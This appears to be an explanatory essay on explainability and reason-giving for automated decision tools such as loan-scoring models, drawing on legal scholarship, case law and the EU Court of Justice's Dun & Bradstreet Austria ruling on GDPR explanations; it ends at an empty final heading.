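# Explainability requirements for automated decision-making tools, and why legal responsibility calls for explanations in natural language

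## What does it mean for a decision tool to be explainable?

A decision tool is software that makes, or materially shapes, a decision about a person. Banks use such tools to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The output may be a score, a place in a ranking or a refusal. A tool is explainable to the extent that someone can describe, in terms the listener can follow, how it got from the information about a person to that output.

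Officials have not agreed on one definition of explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, collects several from financial regulation, which differ mostly in who is supposed to understand the tool. US banking agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD defines it by whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about, so a tool could easily meet the US definition without meeting the OECD's. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, defines it by how far anyone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

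### Written rules and fitted models

Some decision tools apply rules that a person wrote. A lender might decide to refuse anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, and have a programmer put that rule into the software. The lender can then explain why it chose 40 per cent, and someone can point to the line of code that settled a given case.

Most of the dispute about explainability concerns tools built with machine learning. The developer (the organisation that builds or sells the tool) starts with records of past cases, such as several hundred thousand old loans and whether each borrower repaid. Each recorded fact about a borrower, such as total debt or years in the current job, is a feature. A fitting procedure searches for the combination of features that best predicts repayment in the old records. The result is a model, a formula (sometimes a very long one) that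 turns a new applicant's features into a score. The deployer (the organisation that uses the tool and is responsible for the decision) sets a pass mark and refuses applicants who score below it, but nobody at any stage has written down a reason for refusing them.

Some fitted models are simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) lists linear models, decision trees and sets of if-then rules as the few kinds that researchers recognise as interpretable in this sense. A large neural network is not interpretable in this sense and is usually called a black box. Explaining a black box requires a separate method, which produces a post-hoc explanation, one made after the fact that only approximates the model. An explanation is faithful when the reasons it states are the ones that produced the output.

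### One refusal, three questions

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a loan. The lender's tool gives her a score of 33, below the pass mark of 50, and the lender refuses her. She has high debts, recently missed a payment, and has been in her job for only a short time.

She might ask how the model works in general, that is, which features it uses and how much weight each tends to have across all applicants. Computer scientists call the answer a global explanation. Or she might ask why it gave her 33, which calls for a local explanation, one that holds for her case. The two can differ. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income overall, while credit history decides a particular application. A truthful description of the model could therefore leave her worrying about the wrong feature.

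She might also accept both answers and ask why any of this is an acceptable ground for turning her down. Only this last question calls for a justification, which is an account of why a decision is acceptable under the rules that govern it. Those rules lie outside the tool, whereas an explanation describes the tool itself. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues follow the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri in holding that justifying an automated decision means showing that it is "legally acceptable (correct, lawful, and fair)". Górski draws the same distinction using the example of a court. Nobody expects a judgment to report which of the judge's neurons fired, but much technical explanation of automated decisions is equivalent to such a report.

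Scholars disagree about what a justification should justify. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) take it to justify using the model on everyone, which depends on whether the model is reliable, fair and legitimate. Malgieri takes it to justify the individual decision. The loan applicant has reason to want both. A lender may prove that its tool predicts default well and treats different groups alike, yet have refused her because of a missed payment that belongs on someone else's file. Or her file may be accurate, but the lender should not have been using the tool at all.

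Official language often fails to separate explaining a decision from justifying it. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says the main aim of explaining a decision is to justify a particular result to the person it affects. It then distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation governed the tool's design and use properly, from outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind one decision in everyday language. So an organisation that promises "an explanation" may mean an account of an applicant's score, a defence of the decision to refuse her, or a description of its good governance of the tool.

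### What an explanation has to contain

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard, defines "explanation" more narrowly than everyday usage does. An explanation is a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A general statement of the rules, like a recipe for a cake, does not qualify. The definition therefore covers why the applicant scored 33, but not how the model works in general.

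The group also set a test of content. An explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input determined or influenced the output, and it does so if it can answer at least one of the following:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

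The lender could tell the refused applicant that it counted her debts, the missed payment and her short time in the job against her, ideally listing them in order of weight. It could tell her whether she would have passed without the missed payment. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in her data for the decision to change. Or it could explain why an applicant with much the same debts got the loan when she did not. Doshi-Velez and colleagues value this last kind of explanation as a check on consistency. A bank may treat income as decisive, but it should not give income more weight in one case than in another just like it.

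A tester can get any of these answers without examining the model's internals, by changing one input, running the tool again and seeing whether the decision changes. The group therefore distinguished explanation from transparency, and argued that machines could generally supply the kind of explanation the law already demands of people without exposing trade secrets. This requires inputs that correspond to things people have words for, such as debts and job tenure, rather than the pixels of a photograph.

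The test measures influence, so it can establish that an applicant was refused a loan because of a short time in a job, but not whether that is a fair reason to refuse someone. Where the law forbids a factor outright, showing its influence almost settles that question. The group observed that if changing only an applicant's race changes the outcome, the law requires no further information about the model.

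### Too complex to follow, or too strange to accept

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes several complaints that people tend to conflate. A company may keep its model secret, and reading software takes training, but both problems existed in decision-making long before machine learning. The other two problems, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, set machine learning apart. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them even with full access. It is nonintuitive when people can understand the rules but cannot make sense of the statistical relationships behind them.

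Selbst and Barocas relate a model's degree of inscrutability to four mathematical properties. In a linear model, every extra thousand pounds of debt changes the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, more debt always moves the score in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a low-dimensional model has few features to keep in mind. As a model loses these properties, people lose the ability to work through its calculations in their heads, and understanding the model requires at least that.

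Even an old points system can be hard to explain. One that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980 gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months. Those who had lived there for between six months and about a year and a half got 30, the next group got 27, and the score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. A short letter to the applicant would have to leave out most of this, and time at an address was only one of the features scored.

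The standard example of a nonintuitive rule comes from another legal scholar, Pauline Kim, who cites a finding that employees who installed a different web browser from the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could state a hiring rule based on this finding in one sentence. A rejected candidate would understand the rule but not why the choice of browser is relevant to the job.

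Kim argues that if nobody can tell a convincing story about such a link, and the model disadvantages a protected group, using the model should be illegal. Selbst and Barocas object that this uses the ability to tell a story as a substitute for legitimacy. They concede that intuition sometimes works very well. When Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted complications from pneumonia, they found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that this was misleading, because asthma patients had done better by going to hospital earlier and getting faster, more focused treatment. If the model had associated skin cancer with a lower risk instead, the doctors would have had no such story and could not have told whether the link was a fluke or a discovery. People also invent good stories for false patterns, and part of the purpose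 of machine learning is to find true patterns that people would miss.

Selbst and Barocas instead want an answer to the question "Why are these the rules?", and they look for it in records of how the developer built the tool. For instance, a lender can design its model to avoid defaults or to make the most profit. That choice affects who falls below the pass mark, but it doesn't appear in the formula. Such records can show that the developer took care, but they don't by themselves make a strange rule fair, so the browser candidate might read them all and remain unconvinced.

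The invented loan case is easy by this measure, since anyone can see why a lender cares about debts and missed payments. In 2018, credit models mostly used features like these, and Selbst and Barocas thought this was probably because US law had long required lenders to give reasons.

### Who needs an answer, and for what

A person affected by a lender's or agency's decision can use the reasons for it in two ways. If she has been refused a loan and wants to get it next year, she needs recourse, which is a change she can make that would alter the decision. For that purpose, she accepts the refusal as sound. If she instead thinks the refusal is wrong and wants the lender to revoke it, she and the lender are adversaries, and she needs enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. Huang and Grote point out that the facts useful for these two aims tend not to overlap. Recourse depends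 on features she can change, such as her debts, while a complaint of discrimination depends on features she mostly cannot change, such as race or age. A lender that only advises her to pay down her debts may have told her nothing she could use in a complaint.

In either case she is a layperson. Górski argues that numerical weights are no use to her, and that she needs the facts of her case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument that connects them. Some of the evidence is indirect and comes from studies in which lawyers struggled to make sense of text that software had highlighted as relevant. Loan applicants would probably do no better with a table of weights.

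The employee or official who signs the decision must judge whether to follow the score and then give the applicant reasons. If that person is meaningfully involved, the ICO expects the organisation to tell the applicant how and why that person reached the judgement with the tool's help. Górski compares this to a Polish court hearing an expert witness. The court may adopt the expert's opinion, and usually does, but it cannot justify its ruling merely by noting that an expert gave an opinion.

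The deployer has a heavier burden than the affected person. Huang and Grote give developers and deployers the task of proving that a model is reliable, whereas the affected person has to find the error in her own case. In a bank, several groups share this work. Many of the supervisory guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed expect directors to understand models well enough to challenge them, and the guidelines require validators who are independent of a model's builders to test whether the model is conceptually sound. Engineers also want explanations, mainly to find faults. According to surveys that Górski cites, banks use interpretability chiefly for this internal purpose, so a tool that a bank sincerely describes as explainable may be of no use to a customer who wants an explanation.

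A regulator needs to see many decisions at once to tell whether the tool refuses women, or people from one district, more often than others. A refused applicant cannot tell, because she knows only her own outcome. Regulators also need more technical detail. According to guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, auditors and supervisors will require more comprehensive technical information than policyholders.

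A court comes last, often long after the decision, and has to judge whether it was lawful. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in many US civil cases the claimant first presents evidence of a wrongful decision, and the defendant must then give an innocent explanation or concede the error. The factor in dispute may emerge only then. A doctor sued by a patient can still answer a question that nobody thought to ask at the time of the diagnosis. A decision tool can help answer such a question only if the deployer kept the data from the original decision and that data covers the factor in dispute. For example, no one can check whether a tool used another feature as a stand-in for age if the records don't include people's ages.

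## Why does legal responsibility call for reasons in words?

If the refused loan applicant goes to court, she will sue the lender. She cannot sue the tool that gave her a score of 33, because only people and organisations can be legally responsible for a decision. The argument for reasons in ordinary words starts from that fact and has five steps:

1. The lender is responsible for the refusal, whatever tool it used.
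2. A responsible person answers for a decision by giving reasons for it.
3. Courts and regulators test those reasons against rules.
4. People write the rules, the claims, the defences and the judgments in ordinary language.
5. So someone has to put the tool's output into words before the lender can defend the refusal or the applicant can attack it.

Each step is broadly right, but most have exceptions that matter for decision tools.

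### Testing the steps

Responsibility is simplest when one person makes the whole decision. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) describes how large organisations divide the work among people who set the goals, people who turn those goals into criteria, and people who apply the criteria to each case. In a bank, for example, the directors may want fewer defaults, data scientists build a model to predict them, and a loan officer sends an applicant the refusal. The applicant can still hold the bank as a whole responsible, but the bank can answer her properly only if these people can explain their work to one another. That is difficult at every stage if none of them can understand the tool.

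Not everyone who is legally responsible has to give reasons. A manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes, whatever its reasons for making the product that way. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), adds the trial judge who says only "sustained" or "overruled", and the US Supreme Court, which declines to hear thousands of cases a year without saying why. Trials would stall if judges had to explain every ruling.

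English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but judges require them where a court could not otherwise scrutinise the decision. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the Court of Appeal explained that judges must give reasons because the losing party should know why they lost, and because a judge who has to write reasons is more likely to base the decision on the evidence. Both grounds apply well to a refused benefit claim, but less directly to a private lender, which must give reasons mainly because particular statutes require them.

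The best-known US test of an official's reasons comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had scrapped a rule that required car makers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Supreme Court held that it had not justified the change. An agency must give a satisfactory explanation for its action, including "a rational connection between the facts found ...". Judges rarely know enough about car safety to redo an agency's work, so, as Strandburg explains, they check its record for illogical or inconsistent reasoning, important factors it ignored and workable alternatives it never considered. A reviewer can find such faults only in an argument, not in a number such as 33. *State Farm* binds federal agencies, not banks, but a judge in a discrimination case similarly checks whether a bank's innocent explanation fits the facts.

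The claim that law works in ordinary language needs the most qualification, because many legal rules depend on numbers. Many US states treat any driver above a set blood-alcohol level as intoxicated, and the officer does not have to explain why that level matters. Legal scholar Frank Pasquale likewise accepts in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) that a driver filmed passing a red light needs only a simple description of what happened. A blood-alcohol reading has legal force because legislators wrote a rule that provides it, and they can defend the limit in public.

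A legislature could do the same for a decision tool. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, point out that if a statute expressly required officials to rely on a risk score, an official could explain each decision by citing the statute. The legislature would then have to defend the score. As far as Sarid and Ben-Zvi know, however, most statutes that give officials their powers do not mention machine learning.

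Even an authorised number is enough without an explanation only when the official applying it has no discretion. Strandburg contrasts the blood-alcohol limit with the US federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must calculate and consider but may depart from. Anyone can apply the limit without knowing its basis, but a judge who does not know why the guidelines suggest a particular sentence cannot sensibly decide whether the defendant is an exception. Most decision tools that advise officials also leave them discretion, so these officials need to know the reasons for the advice too.

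### What a reason commits its giver to

A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Schauer made this point in "Giving Reasons" (*Stanford Law Review*, 1995) and returned to the subject in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin "because the patient has high cholesterol" has given a reason to prescribe it to every similar patient, although other reasons may sometimes outweigh it.

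Anyone who gives a reason takes on a commitment. If a woman tells a friend that she gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may fairly ask her to support another charity that does the same. She can refuse, but she will need to point to a difference between the charities or say that she has run out of money. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people come to rely on both. A court that gives a reason is therefore expected to follow it in later cases, including ones it could not have foreseen.

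Courts do not always follow the reasons they give. In *Shelley v Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from buying houses because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when the state's courts enforce it. The same reasoning would have covered many wills and trespass claims with a racial motive, but the Court was unwilling to apply it to them. Because the Court had put its reasoning in writing, critics could show that the Court had not followed it.

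A lender that tells the applicant only that she scored 33 commits itself to very little. It implies that it will refuse anyone who scores below 50, but doesn't say what leads to such a score. If it lent next week to someone with larger debts and a more recent missed payment, she could not accuse it of inconsistency, because it never said that debts or missed payments counted against her. If it had told her, "We refused you because you missed a payment in the last six months," she or a regulator could ask why it had lent to other customers who had missed one. The lender might have a good answer, but it would have to say what made those customers different, and that would commit it to a further reason.

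An applicant who wants to know whether the lender treats people like her alike needs to know which similarities count. The tool gives the same score every time it receives the same data, which arguably makes it more consistent than any judge. That consistency is not enough for her, because two applicants rarely have exactly the same data, and the lender can fit a new model next month.

Because reasons are general, giving them can also be difficult for the lender. Its model may count a missed payment heavily against someone who has just changed jobs and hardly at all against someone who has not. If the lender gives "a missed payment" as its reason, it implies that missed payments generally lead to refusal, and its later decisions may contradict this. A narrower reason, such as a missed payment soon after a change of job, would be safer. Schauer notes that courts often choose narrow reasons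 too, because a broad one restricts what they can do in cases they cannot yet foresee.

### Hidden minds and the design of rules

A judge's written reasons may not describe how the judge reached the decision. Schauer reports the view of the Legal Realists, a school of mainly American lawyers, that judges often see the outcome they want almost at once and then search for legal support. On that view, a judicial opinion gives the best legal case for an outcome the judge has already chosen. This seems to weaken the case for demanding reasons from the users of decision tools. If judges compose their reasons afterwards, it is not obvious why a lender should have to explain how it actually reached its decision.

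Strandburg replies that the law requires reasons because human minds are hidden and prone to bias and error. Nobody expects an official to report her own thought processes accurately, but she must produce something that other people can check without seeing into her mind. If that is right, a model's opacity strengthens the case for requiring reasons from whoever uses it.

Strandburg also argues that having to explain their decisions makes people more careful, both when they design rules and when they apply them. She calls this the "show your work" effect. People who have to explain their reasoning tend to notice gaps in it, especially if they expect outsiders to read the explanation. A US agency that makes a regulation normally has to publish a proposal with its reasons and data, take public comments, and respond to the main criticisms in the final version. Because a court may later examine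 this record, the agency has an incentive to make rules it can defend.

Much of the work of building a decision tool could go through the same process. Suppose a court wants a tool to help it decide which defendants to release before trial. The judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to commit a serious crime, but the available data may record only arrests for any offence, which are a loose and biased substitute. The developer can explain why it used arrests, and a defendants' group can object, even if nobody understands the model's calculations. Strandburg lists other choices that people can explain in the same way: which parts of the decision to automate, which features to use, where the training data came from, how the developer tested the model, and how officials should combine its output with other information.

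Public bodies often buy their tools from outside companies under confidentiality agreements, so the officials who adopt a tool may never see these explanations. The formula that turns features into a score may also remain impossible to understand, even with good records. Strandburg thinks records may be enough to expose careless or biased design but are a poor way to anticipate unusual cases. A person who can read a rule can imagine someone for whom it would work badly. The pneumonia researchers could in principle have foreseen the misleading asthma pattern from their data, but they noticed it only when they had a model they could read.

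A duty to give reasons may improve decisions less than lawyers suppose. Stiglitz writes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that sceptical scholars have long doubted whether public reasons work, and in *Empty Reasons* (2025) found little observational evidence on whether having to give reasons makes officials pursue a statute's aims. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, write that people expect written reasons to lead to more careful thought and closer adherence to the law. Listeners can also be too easily satisfied. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The empty reason stopped working when the stranger had many pages to copy.

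The argument from responsibility does not depend entirely on this evidence. Even if writing reasons did not improve a lender's decisions, an applicant would still need those reasons to challenge a decision. But the claim that having to give reasons disciplines designers is about behaviour, and so far it rests more on lawyers' experience than on measurement.

### Who has to do the reasoning?

Software can now write reasons as well as calculate scores. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI system to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it. Pasquale objects that the referee may simply approve plausible text. He argues that in many cases a responsible human should work out the reasons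 in response to the claimant's arguments, not just check the draft for factual mistakes.

His strongest legal support comes from Australia. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister had to decide whether to protect an area near Hindmarsh Island from development. The statute required him to consider the representations people had made. Some came from Aboriginal women who did not want to disclose publicly why the land was sacred, and he relied on a summary instead of reading the representations himself. The Federal Court held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett said the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he had to know their contents and judge their worth himself. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

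If a human adviser's summary was not enough, a machine's summary or draft ruling would seem to fail for the same reason, however accurate it was. Pasquale also argues that a language model only predicts words and lacks the lived experience to appreciate a claimant's situation. *Tickner* is more useful to him than that argument because the duty in the case depends on who must decide under the statute, not on what language models are like.

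The duty has limits, however. The judges were interpreting a statute that gave this task to the minister personally, and many statutes let officials delegate. Pasquale mentions a later immigration case with more than 700 pages of submissions, and asks only that the minister consider the core arguments and the points that could decide the case, not read every page. He also exempts simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a sport fishing licence, if the applicant can appeal to a person.

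The claim is harder to support from US law, which emphasises explanation over personal consideration. Pasquale points out that *State Farm* requires an agency to "articulate" its explanation, and he takes the word to suggest thought, but one verb is weak evidence for the claim. Courts applying *State Farm* normally review a record that many staff members compiled, and do not ask which of them did the thinking.

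A duty to think is also hard to enforce in any setting, because a signature looks the same whether the referee spent five minutes or three hours on the case. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered auditing how carefully officials think, but doubts that such audits would be easy or cheap. He also argues that approving other people's work without much scrutiny is sometimes a sensible response to overload.

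An inscrutable score remains a problem even when a human is required to think about the case. As Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out, the official must still decide whether to rely on the prediction and then justify that choice. A loan officer may read the whole file carefully and still not know why the tool gave the applicant a score of 33.

### Respect, motives and the double standard

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that respect for the affected person's agency requires giving reasons. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power". They imagine an official who refuses someone benefits and will not say why. She explains only who appointed her, which laws she acts under and how she guards against bias. This may all be true and reassuring, but she has not treated the claimant as someone able to understand and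 assess the decision. They think an agency does much the same when it describes how a developer built and tested a tool but cannot say why the tool assessed this claimant as it did.

The agency might answer that the test results give it a good reason to trust the tool. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that officials sometimes have to act on indirect reasons like this. When the facts favour neither of two options, an official can only explain why she had to choose quickly or err on the side of caution. A prediction is different because it rests on facts that make one outcome more likely than the other, and the agency acts on those facts without being able to tell the claimant what they are.

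Sarid and Ben-Zvi then answer the objection that human brains are just as inscrutable by distinguishing causes from reasons. Suppose a woman who cannot digest lactose turns down a slice of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. Events in her brain caused her to refuse. Her belief about the milk was her motivating reason, meaning the consideration she thought favoured refusing and acted on. She had no normative reason, meaning a consideration that actually favours the action, because the cake contained no milk. They argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, and that people can usually state theirs when asked. People sometimes lie about their reasons or mistake them, but that does not make human reasoning inscrutable in general.

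In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2025), Slosser and Olsen reply that a justification does not depend on anyone's motivation. A decision can be legally sound even if the official's private motive had nothing to do with the law. An official who explains a decision reconstructs the institution's reasons, not her own. If an AI system can produce justifying reasons as good as a human's, they see no further reason to object to its lack of motives. They add that people tend to invent explanations for their own behaviour, which is one of the main reasons legal systems came to require reviewable decisions.

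*Department of Commerce v New York* (2019) gives each side some support. The US commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the answers would help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation because the evidence suggested it was not the real reason, though the Court did not hold that such a question could never be justified. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications", which supports Sarid and Ben-Zvi. But US courts ordinarily judge an agency's stated reasons, and look behind them only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. That ordinary practice is closer to Slosser and Olsen's account.

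The loan applicant needs a justification that is both good and faithful to how the tool reached its output. The lender could send her a well-written letter that cites her high debts, a lawful ground for refusal, when the tool had marked her down for her short time in the job. She might then spend a year paying off debts and be no closer to a loan. Slosser and Olsen recognise the danger of persuasive but false explanations and want institutions robust enough to guard against it. To do that, someone has to compare the stated reasons with what produced the output.

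Other critics of strict explainability rules complain of a double standard. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Human decision-makers often could not meet that standard. A credit officer may form a view of a well-dressed applicant within seconds and never realise that the clothes influenced it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witness to believe, even though nobody can fully reconstruct how the judge formed it. A review of psychological research found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways. The critics conclude that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a human or a machine decides.

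The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people can explain behaviour by describing physical processes, by describing how something is designed to work, or by citing beliefs and goals. Someone who stays at home on a Saturday night gives the third kind of explanation when she says she is saving for a house. The critics say an adequate explanation of an automated decision would be at a similar level. A car insurer, for example, might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night.

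This is a good objection to anyone who insists on a full technical account of a model's internals. Sarid and Ben-Zvi do not, since they think a description of brain processes would justify nothing either. But the lender must still give reasons. If a loan officer had refused the applicant without using software, the lender would have to defend the refusal in words, and equal treatment of humans and machines means that it must do the same when it uses a tool. Similarly, the insurer's statement about night driving becomes a commitment in Schauer's sense only if the insurer accepts it as its own reason and is prepared to apply it to other drivers.

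Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe the loss of reasons as a drawback that greater accuracy and speed may often justify, and they do not conclude that agencies should give up inscrutable tools. But they also worry about the cumulative effect. The sociologist Max Weber called the modern world "disenchanted" because people believe that they could find out how the forces governing their lives work, if they wanted to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi warn, without predicting it, that people may lose that belief about the state if tools that nobody understands come to influence enough decisions about benefits, bail and visas.

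### The model itself need not work by reasons

The five steps place a duty on the lender but do not require its model to reason like a lawyer. Judges may reach decisions by intuition if they can then support them in law, and a breath-testing device has no reasons at all. Likewise, the lender may use any statistical model, provided that someone can truthfully say what led to the score and defend that as a ground for refusal. An interpretable model may make this much easier, but the argument does not require one.

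People sometimes don't need an explanation of how the model reached its output. Sarid and Ben-Zvi exclude face recognition from their criticism for this reason. The software's calculations may be impossible to follow, but an official can compare the two photographs, see whether they show the same person, and defend the decision by pointing to the faces. A loan officer cannot check a prediction of default in this way, because when the loan is refused, the applicant has not yet had the chance to repay.

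## What must people be told in the European Union?

Two EU laws entitle people to information about decisions like the loan refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, mainly covers decisions that software makes on its own. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, also covers some decisions that a person makes with a tool's help. For now, a refused applicant can rely on the GDPR with much more confidence than on the AI Act, partly because the EU's highest court has ruled on what the GDPR requires.

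### The text of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives the examples of the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The right has exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

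Articles 13, 14 and 15 set out what the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, must tell that person. The controller may be the lender or a credit agency that scores people for lenders. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else. Article 15 lets her ask for information later, including after a refusal. All three entitle her to know about automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her. Under Article 12, the controller must provide all this concisely and in clear, plain language.

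None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital does not create rights by itself.

### The argument of 2017

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to explanation of automated decisions. They relied on the difference between global and local explanations. Under Articles 13 and 14, controllers normally have to provide information before any decision exists, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought it should have the same meaning. They also cited the drafting history, in which the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text but the final version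 left it in the recital. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi wanted legislators to create such a right.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, in particular to contest the decision. They also doubted that global and local explanations were separate. If a tool always gives the same output for the same data, anyone who understands it well enough can work out why it gave the loan applicant a score of 33.

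In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by arguing that it only supplies the score and the lender decides.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The dispute about explanation in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment began with a mobile phone contract. A phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

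CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her any more because of a trade secret. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score showing that her credit standing was very good, which did little to explain why she could not have a €10 contract.

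In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK, finding that the firm had either failed to give her meaningful information or at least failed to explain properly why it could not. CK then asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the firm comply. The city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what information the firm was required to give her.

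The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the firm had to provide at least:

- the personal data about CK that it had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which it gave different data the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the firm had produced under the same calculation rule in the six months before and after her own score. CK could then have recalculated her result and compared it with other people's, which is the kind of consistency check that Doshi-Velez and colleagues valued.

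The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information did not match the facts, since the firm had disclosed a good score but the real assessment had led to a refusal. The court reasoned that if people could not verify what they were told, any controller could give them false information and the right of access would be useless. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" had to contain, whether CK must be able to check it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets.

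### What the Court decided

The Court began with the word "meaningful" and compared its equivalents in the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR emphasise that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The English and German words can suggest both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot satisfy only the easiest one.

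The Court then reasoned that the main purpose of the information, in a fully automated decision, is to let the person express her view and contest the outcome, which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. In paragraph 57 it therefore held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced for her. This largely settled the argument of 2017 in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court cited Recital 71, but it found the right in the binding text of Article 15.

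The Court also held in paragraph 59 that a controller does not satisfy Article 15 merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court added in paragraph 61 that complexity does not remove this duty, so a lender must meet it even if it chooses a model nobody can follow.

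Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient, for profiling like CK's, for the firm to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. The Court did not say that a counterfactual would always be enough, so lenders cannot assume that providing one ensures compliance.

The Court dealt with trade secrets in paragraphs 74 to 76. A controller that thinks the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. Dun & Bradstreet could still argue that its formula was secret,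 but the authority or court would decide whether that justified withholding information.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute itself (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The Vienna court therefore still had to decide what CK should receive, more than five years after she won her case in Austria.

### Plain words and the problem of checking them

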